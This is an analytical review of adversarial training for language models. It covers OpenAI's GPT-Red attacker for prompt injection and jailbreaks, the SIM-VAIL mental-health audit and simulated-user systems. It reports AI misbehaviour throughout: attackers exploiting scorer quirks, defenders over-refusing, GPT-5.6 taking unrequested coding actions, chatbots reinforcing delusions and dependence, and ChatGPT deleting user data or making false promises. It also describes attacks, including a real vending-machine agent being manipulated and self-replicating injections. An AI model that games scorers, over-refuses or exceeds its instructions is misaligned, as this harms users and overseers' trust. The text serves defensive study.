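OpenAI uses many defenders because, in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as attackers had in the smaller studies. When defenders are strong against different attacks, a trick that beats one may fail against the next, so the attacker does better if it probes each defender for its particular weakness. In one test, an early version trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks that beat one of them did not always beat the other eight, which is good evidence that the attacker tailored its attacks. The evidence that the finished GPT-Red produces varied attacks is weaker, because OpenAI's researchers judged this by reading examples, whereas Liu and colleagues had counted tactics.

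The limits on editing are meant to keep the attacker realistic. It may change one tool result or a few unprivileged files, but it may not edit the file that holds the user's standing instructions or change how a tool works. Without these limits, the attacker could win by methods no outsider could use, and the defender might learn to distrust text it should trust. Some scenarios also cap the attack's length or require it to match the format of the tool result it replaces. When the attacker replaces an image, the new one must keep the facts the defender needs for the user's task. Otherwise, the attacker could spoil the task by removing the answer.

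GPT-Red's access to information is less realistic. After an attempt, it sometimes gets the defender's whole response, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. Few real attackers would know as much. The extra information helps OpenAI find weaknesses, but it makes GPT-Red's success rate a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

Invalid attacks earn zero reward, so the attacker gains nothing by breaking these limits. The jailbreak scenarios need two further checks. One rejects any attack that already contains the harmful material and merely asks for something like a translation, which is much the same trick that Bullwinkel and colleagues had to block. The other rejects conversations that no plausible user would have. The GPT-Red researchers consider their validity checks highly effective, but they base this on inspection and give no error rate.

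Some questionable attacks earned reward. In one direct-injection scenario, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted Chinese characters as a violation, so the attacker won easily even though the defender had done what most people would consider reasonable. The researchers say such tricks are common. A defender trained on these rounds learns to satisfy the scoring program, perhaps by refusing to write Chinese. One of OpenAI's benchmarks for GPT-5.6 consists of attacks that exploit ambiguities in the rules or the scoring, so some of the improvement on that benchmark may come from learning the scorer's quirks.

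The reward for finishing the original task is the main protection against over-refusal. With both conditions in the reward, a defender has to read the email, ignore the malicious part and still write the summary, so it can't earn the reward by never opening the email.

The jailbreak scenarios don't have this protection. In them, the judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible, and the defender is trained to keep that score low. OpenAI wants the defender to give a safe answer when possible and refuse otherwise, but a flat refusal would also get a low score. Any pressure against needless refusals has to come from other parts of the training.

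### What the experiments with smaller defenders found

OpenAI ran controlled experiments on direct injection, using a smaller model from the GPT-5 series as the defender. It compared an attacker that kept learning with two frozen attackers, only one of which could practise on the defender. The defender became robust fastest and ended up most robust on held-out tests when the attacker kept learning. The closest comparison in AdvGame had instead suggested that most of the benefit came from fresh attacks of any kind. OpenAI's result is better evidence for training against an attacker that keeps learning, although it covers only direct injection.

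The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker found simple attacks first and more elaborate ones later. The researchers also tested versions of the attacker saved at different points in training against different versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly all of them, which suggests the attacker did not lose old skills as it learned new ones. Attackers trained against a defender that wasn't learning did well against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat themselves.

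Another experiment compared two strategies for a frozen attacker with a fixed number of tries, sending independent attacks or repeatedly revising a single attack. Revising worked better, and its advantage grew with the number of tries.

OpenAI says it finished training GPT-Red and then used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 therefore took no part in the co-training and trained against an attacker that was no longer learning. Co-training improved the attacker, but GPT-5.6 was exposed only to a set of the resulting attacks. The paper compares GPT-5.6 with earlier products rather than with a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red, so other changes between those products could account for some of the improvement.

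### How strong the attacker is

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a public contest in indirect injection held in late 2025. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%.

These percentages count scenarios, not individual attempts, and GPT-Red could test its attacks on the defender before choosing one. Much of its lead may come from that testing. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. The researchers caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target, since it came before OpenAI began training its models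 on attacks from strong automated attackers.

Two other tests suggest that GPT-Red's skill carries over to new settings. OpenAI ran it three times on ten held-out tasks that involved stealing data from a version of Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress.

The second test targeted an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. This shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on a real system, though the test covered only one vending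 machine.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

The lowest failure rate in the July announcement is 0.05%, for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red's direct injection attempts. The test used held-out scenarios, but GPT-Red had also supplied GPT-5.6's training attacks. A model could do well on this test by learning patterns in GPT-Red's attacks, as Redwood Research suspected its injury classifier had done with its contractors' attacks.

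OpenAI also reports that Sol failed one-sixth as often on its hardest direct-injection benchmark as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The announcement doesn't name that model or give the two failure rates. The drop could be from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%, which would have very different consequences for users.

The *GPT-Red* paper reports the clearest example of training fixing a specific weakness. Early in the project, an attacker model found that it could pass off malicious text as the defender's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of one collection of such attacks, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 had very probably seen similar attacks in training, so the result shows that training can fix a known weakness but is weaker evidence that it protects against unknown ones.

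Indirect attacks worked more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures from August, when 3.77% of attempts succeeded against Sol. The table compares this with the other main tests of GPT-5.6.

| Attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, direct | Scenarios | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red, indirect | Scenarios | 3.77% |
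| GPT-Red, hardest attacks and unused task data | Stronger attacks, or new data and task types | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 contest | Attackers and scenarios | None |

The third row shows how much harder the tests are when they differ from the training material. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each type of task and excluded agentic coding from this part of the training. Resistance on these tests rose to between 50% and 89%. GPT-5.6's training carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, which is evidence of general robustness. A large share of the attacks still succeeded, though scoring errors sometimes make a perfect result impossible.

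The human attacks in the last row are more independent of GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, once the researchers corrected one scoring error. But people wrote these attacks in 2025 and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Humans had also succeeded in only 13% of the scenarios against GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.6 had little room to improve.

A low failure rate can still add up, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

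$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a 3.77% success rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. At 0.05%, it would take nearly 1,400. In practice, some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a difficult one help less than this calculation implies. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. The tests also left out OpenAI's other safeguards, and TechRepublic rightly warns against reading the percentages as the odds of a real breach.

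Older tests make it harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes a test of known injections that arrive through connected services such as email. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them, GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them. Most of this improvement came with GPT-5.2, so the precursors did not contribute to it if they entered training with GPT-5.3, as the announcement says. Resistance to a harder set, using search and other tools, rose more gradually, from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

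### Persistent and vulnerable users

The improvement did not extend to users who try to talk a model into giving harmful help. In the preview card's tests against attackers that adapt and escalate over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) also describes the versions released in ChatGPT that August as comparable to recent predecessors in resisting these attacks. OpenAI regards this test as provisional, but the result fits the limits stated in the GPT-Red paper. GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks, jailbreaks, and attacks that involve images.

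OpenAI separately tests its models with simulated users in mental distress. In August, 90.1% of Sol's replies in the simulated self-harm conversations complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the ChatGPT model it replaced. Resistance to malicious emails evidently does not guarantee good behaviour with people in crisis. However, OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in bad responses in its experiments with live users and was still investigating the difference.

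### Over-refusal

An agent trained against injections can over-refuse in ways that ordinary refusal tests would miss. If a user asks it to follow the installation instructions in a downloaded file, it should generally do so, but an agent that has learned to distrust every instruction in a file will ignore them or stop. Rewarding task completion should discourage this as long as enough training tasks include instructions in files that the user wants the agent to follow.

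In its announcement of *GPT-Red*, OpenAI says it tested for over-refusal, using tasks it designed, and for lost capability. It reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. The paper also lists over-refusal among its measurements, but neither source gives figures. This is a significant gap because over-refusal was the main drawback of the strongest defences in the smaller studies.

Indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 models. Both rates were slightly lower than the rate against the more capable Sol. Training may have worked better on the smaller models, or they may have been less able to carry out the attacker's instructions.

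The opposite risk is that a model rewarded for finishing tasks may become too persistent. OpenAI found that in coding work GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though it rarely did. Nothing links this to GPT-Red, and OpenAI trains its models on many other tasks. Still, a reward that covers only the attacker's goal and the user's task would not discourage such behaviour.

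### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes training that scales up the GPT-Red approach. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded in 0.21% of attempts against Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for direct attacks fell to 0.01%. OpenAI considers the direct test saturated, meaning it can no longer show much improvement.

Astra's tests also help show whether a model has merely learned to resist the attackers used in its training. Astra refused most of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of which came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. It also resisted multi-turn attackers better than earlier models did, whereas GPT-5.6 had made little progress against them. OpenAI held these multi-turn attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on. This is better evidence of general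 robustness than any result against GPT-Red alone. However, OpenAI also introduced new training techniques for Astra, so GPT-Red may not be responsible for the improvement.

The most independent evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Its benchmark uses 1,810 indirect attacks selected from contests it ran earlier in 2026. Gray Swan estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed, which averaged 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

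Failures fell about eighteenfold in OpenAI's own indirect tests and about threefold in Gray Swan's. Only a small part of this difference arises because OpenAI counted single attempts and Gray Swan counted sets of 15. If the 15 attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a three-and-a-half-fold drop. The remaining gap is consistent with some of Astra's resistance being specific to GPT-Red, although the two tests also use different scenarios. Even a threefold drop against outside attacks is substantial, but it may overstate the gain because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled and used attacks from contests held months before Astra's release.

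Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red discovered injections that spread between agents in simulation, as a computer worm does. The affected agents copied the malicious instructions into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such attacks. Outside commentators recommend that companies also restrict which agents can write to files or send messages.

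## SIM-VAIL and the choice of edge cases

GPT-Red's training steers it towards whatever weakness the defender has. But a developer who worries about people in distress must first decide which people to simulate. The choice matters because the same reply can suit one person and harm another. For instance, reassurance comforts most people but can prolong the symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

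In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) choose their simulated users by crossing two lists of traits. Their system, SIM-VAIL, tests models without training them. It has every part of a training loop except the final update, so it gives a good idea of what a developer would get by building edge-case users this way.

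### Thirty users from two lists

The first list contains five psychiatric vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of rejection and abandonment. The second contains six things that a user might want from a chatbot:

- agreement with a distorted belief
- permission for a risky step, or help with it
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
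- a close and exclusive bond with the chatbot
- agreement that nothing is really wrong
- admiration for suffering or for an extreme state of mind

Each pairing makes one simulated user, for a total of 30. Depression paired with avoidance, for example, produces someone who has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy and keeps checking that it's fine to take a break from life. Psychosis paired with admiration produces someone who regards their suspicions as a special gift and invites the chatbot to agree.

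Three clinical psychiatrists wrote the profiles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all the users. It was told to stay in character while planning messages likely to draw a harmful reply. It was also told not to ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, so a chatbot gains little here by merely refusing such requests.

Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended when the simulated user decided that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns (a turn is one message and its reply). SIM-VAIL runs on Petri, an open-source tool for testing models with simulated users.

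### Scoring and clinical validation

Claude Opus 4.5 scored each whole conversation and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn, on scales from 1 to 10. Thirteen of the scales cover behaviors relevant to mental health, such as reinforcing false beliefs or inviting dependence. The main results use an overall scale for "concerning behavior".

The turn scores help locate where a conversation goes wrong. However, the turn judge was given only one message and its reply at a time, so it could miss reassurance that becomes harmful only when repeated. A conversation's average turn score still had a correlation of 0.87 with its overall score.

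The first version of the study relied on AI judges and one psychiatrist from the research team. One of the journal's reviewers objected, in the published *Peer Review File* (2026), that this was too little human validation to support the conclusions. The researchers then recruited 27 doctors, who gave 488 ratings of single exchanges. The doctors' ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and 0.41 with one another's.

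The judge therefore did about as well as another doctor would have, but doctors do not agree much on this task. These doctors may also have lacked the right expertise. Only ten gave a specialty, and these were six general practitioners, three non-specialists and an anaesthetist. The team's psychiatrist agreed with the judge more closely, but had also helped write the user profiles.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that models rated their own conversations 0.9 points less concerning, on average, than other models did. The researchers say that no model judged itself in their main analyses. This is true of the whole-conversation scores, but Sonnet 4.5, one of the nine chatbots, judged its own turns and also played the users it was talking to.

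Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge, Sonnet 4.5's average rose to 1.90. That is still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02, although that score comes from the original set-up.

### What the chatbots did

Chatbots gave concerning replies most often to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and least often to those with OCD. Results were worst when users wanted admiration for an extreme state, a dependent bond, or help with something risky. The effect of these intents also depended on the illness, which a test that varied only one of the two would have missed. Chatbots mostly treated users with OCD safely, except when those users sought dependence or help with a risky action.

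The researchers also simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six intents. The chatbots' replies to these users were less concerning, so the requests alone do not explain the results. Newer chatbots generally did better than their predecessors, except for xAI's Grok, whose newer version had the worst score of all. None of the nine chatbots is among the strongest models today.

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute this to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop (the VAIL in the name), in which replies that would support most people reinforce the process behind a particular user's illness. For example, a chatbot that warmly takes a user's side may strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis.

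A reviewer pointed out that rising scores don't prove there is a loop, since a chatbot might escalate regardless of what the user said. In response, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more in each of about 500 conversations. When they rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, the chatbot's reply became less concerning. When they instead replaced the chatbot's reply with a safer one, its later replies were also safer for at least five turns.

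These experiments are good evidence that each side influences the chatbot's next reply, but the second effect was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale. The simulated user was still instructed to seek a failure, which may have limited the benefit.

The researchers found no conversation in which a chatbot showed that it recognised the test. This is only mildly reassuring, because a chatbot can recognise a test without mentioning it.

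### If the scores became rewards

A developer could feed SIM-VAIL's scores into reinforcement learning, but several features that work well in a test would then cause trouble.

Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that developers can overfit a chatbot to a fixed set of questions. Simulated users who improvise are harder to overfit to, but a policy in training would still encounter the same 30 user profiles thousands of times. A useful held-out test would have to keep whole vulnerabilities or intents out of training and use a different model to play the users.

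The judge's errors would also matter more in training than in a test. In a test, many of them cancel out when the researchers average 90 conversations per chatbot. Reinforcement learning would favour any style of reply that the judge scores too highly, such as one that sounds clinically careful but doesn't help the user.

Over-refusal is a risk here too, since a policy could avoid most bad scores by referring every user to a professional. One of the thirteen scales measures therapeutic quality, which should discourage this, but the training would also need healthy users and a reward for giving them ordinary help.

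Another reviewer noted that validating emotions and treating odd experiences as normal are foundations of good therapy for psychosis. SIM-VAIL's marking guide counts validation as concerning only in some cases, such as when it endorses a harmful belief. A judge that penalized validation more broadly would train the policy to avoid good therapeutic practice.

A single overall reward could also hide trade-offs. Conversations about mania and psychosis tended towards overt harm, while those about depression, OCD and attachment tended towards dependence and avoidance. Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that more empathy might reduce overt harm but increase dependence and avoidance.

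Finally, the grid over-represents rare users. Two of its five vulnerabilities are psychosis and mania, so these account for 40% of the conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of either, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A share of conversations isn't directly comparable to a share of users, but the over-representation is clearly several hundredfold.

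Some over-representation is the whole point, since 10,000 ordinary users would include only about seven such people. But it can teach a policy to see illness everywhere. Let π be the share of users who are manic or psychotic. Suppose that a certain message, perhaps about a brilliant plan and very little sleep, comes from a share *a* of them and a share *b* of everyone else. The chance that its sender is ill is

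$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a+(1-\pi)b}$$

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, this chance is 97% in the grid (π = 0.4) and about 3% in ordinary use (π = 0.0007). A policy that learned from the grid to treat the message as a sign of mania would misjudge nearly 30 real users who send it for each one it judged correctly. Mixing in many ordinary users would correct this, provided some of them also send such messages.

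### Four ways to choose difficult users

**Crossing traits** covers every combination of the traits on the lists, including ones a developer would not have thought to test. It misses whatever isn't on the lists. SIM-VAIL, for example, has no users with eating disorders or addictions, and none with two conditions at once. One reviewer objected that SIM-VAIL reduces each condition to "core features", when people express the same condition differently depending on their gender, ethnicity and education. More lists would help, but each one multiplies the number of profiles. Adding four age groups would turn 30 profiles into 120. Every combination is equally common unless the developer weights them. MASP and MIMESIS also start from fixed categories, but theirs are types of difficult customers.

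**A model can generate the goals** in place of the hand-written lists, and an attacker is then trained to reach them. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed this method at OpenAI, before GPT-Red, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to keep the trained attacker from repeating one trick, a collapse that Perez and colleagues had seen.

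A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. In OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), the examples of goals include getting advice on how to steal a car or build a bomb. The model can also extract goals from old collections of attacks. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker, which makes several attempts at each goal. Its reward is a product:

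$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{variety}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

The four parts reward an attack for working, for staying close to a sample attack on the same goal (first attempt only), for differing in style from the attacker's earlier attempts (later attempts only), and for being short. Because the parts are multiplied together, an attacker can't make up for a very low score on one with a high score on another.

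The table gives results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. Attacks were classified as successful or unsuccessful using OpenAI's moderation tool, and higher numbers in the last column mean more varied attacks.

| How the attacker was made | Attacks that succeeded | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, no training | 1% | 0.24 |
| Training for success alone | 96% | 0.02 |
| Training with generated goals | 89% | 0.11 |
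| Generated goals and a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 |

Goals clearly helped, but they covered much less than the list of goals suggests. Beutel and colleagues checked whether each apparently successful attack had achieved its assigned goal. In the third row, only 15% had, and with the multi-attempt version only 3% had. The attacker had learned to trigger the moderation tool and largely ignored what it was supposed to ask for. This did not happen with prompt injections, where the only measure of success was the question specific to each goal.

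The method also suits hostile users better than vulnerable ones. A judge can easily check whether a reply explains how to steal a car, but it is hard to tell from one reply whether a user is slowly coming to depend on the chatbot. The frequency of each kind of user depends on what the model suggests or what the old collection contains, not on how common such users are in real use.

**Searching wherever the current model fails** needs no list. It can find weaknesses that nobody had imagined, and it skips cases the model already handles. The danger is again an attacker that repeats one trick, as the second row of the table shows, and leaves weaknesses that are harder to reach untested.

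Developers can also collect past failures instead of training an attacker. The mental-health tests in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* consist of cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses tests of the same type and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI measures problems in live use to learn how common they are.

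Testing a new model on an old model's failures can also overstate its improvement. Suppose two equally good models each fail on a random 5% of conversations. If the developer tests the new model only on conversations the old one failed, it will pass 95% of them and look far better than the old one.

Results on hard tests can differ greatly from results in ordinary use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Slingshot AI, studied the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. On one published set of suicide-related questions, Ash answered directly 11% of the time. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found three cases involving self-injury in which the user did not get crisis resources, and no such cases involving suicide risk.

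This comparison exaggerates the gap. The researchers ran the test questions without Ash's separate safety system, and some were low-risk questions that a chatbot might reasonably answer. In addition, the clinicians reviewed only conversations that an AI judge had flagged and the safety system had missed. Even so, nobody could have estimated the real rate from the test.

**Mining real use** starts from what happens to real users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and find ones in which the user's mood gets worse. The models then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could have caused the change, and group similar problems.

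Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. Some of the failures would not have come from any list of psychiatric traits or forbidden requests. ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted the user's data. It told someone who had just felt an earthquake that there was no evidence of a recent one. It also promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and kept a user waiting for hours.

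Mining depends on users reacting badly. Sheahan reports that it sometimes finds problems the users had not noticed, but only after their mood has fallen. A manic user who is delighted that the chatbot admires their plan would probably escape notice, and SIM-VAIL found the worst behaviour with this kind of user. Mining also can't find failures that haven't happened yet. It reflects how common different users really are better than the other methods do, but it over-represents people who complain and under-represents those who are happily misled or who leave.

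These methods work best in combination, because one often covers another's gaps. SIM-VAIL already combines two of them: a grid defines each user, and within each cell the simulated user searches for whatever makes the particular chatbot being tested fail. Mining could add the missing rows, and estimates from live use could set how often each row appears.

### How realistic the users are

Weilnhammer and colleagues warn that their simulated users approximate psychiatric conditions and are not calibrated to real patients. They designed the users to stress-test chatbots, so the results don't show how often real conversations go wrong, a point the University of Oxford also stresses. The simulated conversations are also short, at ten turns, while some real users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot.

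The doctors in the validation study rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine, and only 1% as clearly artificial. But they saw one exchange at a time, and a simulated user can sound real in every message without behaving like a real person over a whole conversation.

*SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer test of simulated patients, each of which follows a map of how thoughts, feelings and behaviour affect one another. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about their problems, which deepens their isolation and then their anxiety. The researchers built the maps from 516 published psychotherapy cases. One model plays the patient, and a second tries to reconstruct the map from the conversation. Training rewards the first model more when the reconstruction is closer to the original map.

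Thirty mental-health professionals and trainees each interviewed four simulated patients for 15 minutes, one from SimAI and three from rival systems. SimAI's patients scored highest for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5, but below the best rival for staying in role (3.87 against 4.47) and for challenging the interviewer (3.63 against 3.90). The last score matters especially for training a model against difficult users, because an authentic patient who is easy to talk to gives little practice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that matching the map doesn't prove that real patients work the same way. They also warn that developers who train on simulated users may optimise for quirks of the simulator.

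*DIAL* asks a more useful question for developers, namely whether simulated users cause the same failures as real ones. Its researchers, most of them at Slingshot AI, first trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate users in up to 160,000 real sessions with Ash. They then trained a detector to tell simulated users from real ones. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the detector's estimate, after message *t*, of the chance that the user is real, the message earns

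$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

A message scores well if it makes the user seem more real. The researchers took the two worst messages in each simulated session, generated eight alternatives to each, and trained the simulator to prefer the best. They repeated this twice, with a new detector each time.

They then compared the failure rates of 14 chatbots with simulated users and with real users. The correlation between the two was 0.53 before the work with detectors and 0.82 after the second round. With ordinary language models told to play users, it was between 0.48 and 0.63. These simulated users agreed too readily and were almost never hostile, so they exposed fewer failures.

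A correlation of 0.82 is high, but it is the best of three rounds and rests on only 14 chatbots, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 0.94. The same AI judge counted failures with both real and simulated users, and a human reviewer agreed with only 45% of those it flagged. If the judge makes the same mistakes in both settings, the correlation will overstate how closely the simulated results match the real ones.

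A model in training might learn to recognise simulated users, even those who cause realistic failures, because they leave clues that build up over a conversation. Against the second-round simulator, the detector was right 54% of the time after the first message, hardly better than guessing, and 76% of the time after ten messages. Human reviewers found it harder, and picked out the real session 56% of the time.

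The researchers also tried to improve three chatbots by training them on examples of failures from the simulator as it was before the work with detectors. With simulated users, failures rose significantly in all three chatbots. With real users, they rose significantly in one, from 2.71% of messages to 3.56%, and the other two showed no clear change. *DIAL* presents this as a success for the simulator, because the simulator's results had correctly predicted that the training would not help. The failed training matters more to a developer who wants to train on simulated users, because a simulator that can help to compare chatbots may still be a poor source of training data.

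## MASP and MIMESIS: simulated users trained to be difficult

Ordinary language models are bad at playing difficult users. Their developers trained them to be helpful, and in the *DIAL* tests they agreed too readily. A model that trains with such agreeable users can earn high scores in simulation without getting any better at dealing with real people. Two systems from October 2026, MASP and MIMESIS, try to solve this by training the simulated user too. MASP's user learns to resist persuasion, and MIMESIS's user learns thirteen awkward habits of real users.

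### The soft-user problem

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the same 165 airline and shopping tasks to 451 people and 31 simulated users. All of them used the same customer-service agent, which completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and as many as 77.8% with simulated users. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. Simulated users also tended to volunteer every detail at the start and to complain less. The people were playing assigned roles, so real customers may behave differently from them.

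Better instructions may not fix this. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a description of how people had behaved, some of its behavior became more like theirs, but its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The test included only 50 tasks.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how soft simulated users affect reinforcement learning. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and method, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model instructed to role-play. Another, of the same size, was trained to imitate real users' messages.

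Training with the role-player raised the assistant's score with that role-player from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But in a study with 283 people, participants preferred this assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the imitator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the untrained one.

Testing with a different simulated user gave an early warning. When the imitator played the user, the assistant from role-play training scored 72.9, and the one that had trained with the imitator scored 82.5. Adding traits such as impatience to the role-player helped on an automated benchmark but did not close the gap, and a larger role-player brought no clear improvement. The soft user did no obvious harm here. It just produced a large rise in reward that meant almost nothing to people. (A policy can also exploit one simulated user's habits outright,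 as agents did in the LOGIGEN experiments.)

### MASP's hidden state of mind

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Self-RedTeam team) introduced Mentalized Adversarial Self-Play (MASP) in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*. MASP trains an agent to lead a conversation towards a goal while the simulated user learns to resist. The researchers tried it on four tasks: persuading someone to give to the charity Save the Children, supporting someone in distress, responding with empathy, and bargaining with a seller.

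Each simulated user has a state of mind that changes during the conversation. It consists of a belief, a desire and an intention, each written as a short text, and a number each for receptivity, confidence and emotional tone. The agent has to move this state towards a fixed target. In the target state for the charity task, the user trusts the charity, wants to help children, intends to donate now and has the maximum receptivity of 1.0.

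Two models, a teacher and a student, estimate the user's state. The teacher takes the conversation, the goal and any user profile as input, and its estimate sets the rewards. It was trained on labels GPT-4o wrote for human conversations, and it stays frozen while the agent and simulated user train. The student takes only the conversation as input. The agent receives the student's estimate, while the simulated user receives its own actual state.

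The teacher stays frozen because, if it kept learning from the practice conversations, the agent might gradually train it to register progress that wasn't there. Freezing doesn't remove the teacher's existing errors, which an agent can still learn to exploit. The separation also hides less when there is no user profile, because the two models then receive much the same text.

### Paying the user to resist

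MASP measures progress relative to where each user began. Let *z*<sub>0</sub> be the user's state at the start, *z<sub>t</sub>* the state at turn *t* and *z*\* the target. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, progress is

$$s_t=\frac{v^{\top}A\,(z_t-z_0)}{v^{\top}A\,v},\qquad v=z^*-z_0$$

where *v* is the whole path from start to target and *A* sets how much each part of the state counts. Progress is 0 at the start and 1 at the target. If Δ*s<sub>t</sub>* is the progress made in one exchange and *ẑ<sub>t</sub>* is the student's estimate, the two rewards are

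$$r^{\text{agent}}_t=w_1\,\Delta s_t-w_2\,\lVert \hat z_t-z_t\rVert_A^2,\qquad r^{\text{user}}_t=-w_1\,\Delta s_t+w_3\,q_t$$

The agent's reward rises with progress and falls when the student's estimate of the user is inaccurate. The agent doesn't write this estimate, so it can reduce the error only through what it says, for example by asking questions that get the user to reveal more.

The simulated user earns reward for not moving, plus a rationality score *q<sub>t</sub>* from a judge. The score is +1 for a reply that makes sense given the user's state of mind, −1 for one that doesn't, and 0 if the judge's answer is unusable.

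Without the rationality score, the simulated user's easiest strategy would be to refuse everything. A good argument would then earn the agent no more reward than a bad one, so GRPO, which MASP uses for training, would have few reward differences to learn from. Real people sometimes change their minds when they hear a convincing reason, and the agent can't learn which reasons convince them by practicing with a user who always refuses.

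In the charity task, the weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> are 1, 0.25 and 0.5. A simulated user therefore gains 1 point by switching from an irrational reply to a rational one, as much as it would lose by moving all the way from start to target. Within a single exchange, giving way to a good argument earns a higher reward than refusing unreasonably. Among replies the judge accepts as rational, the one that concedes least still earns the most.

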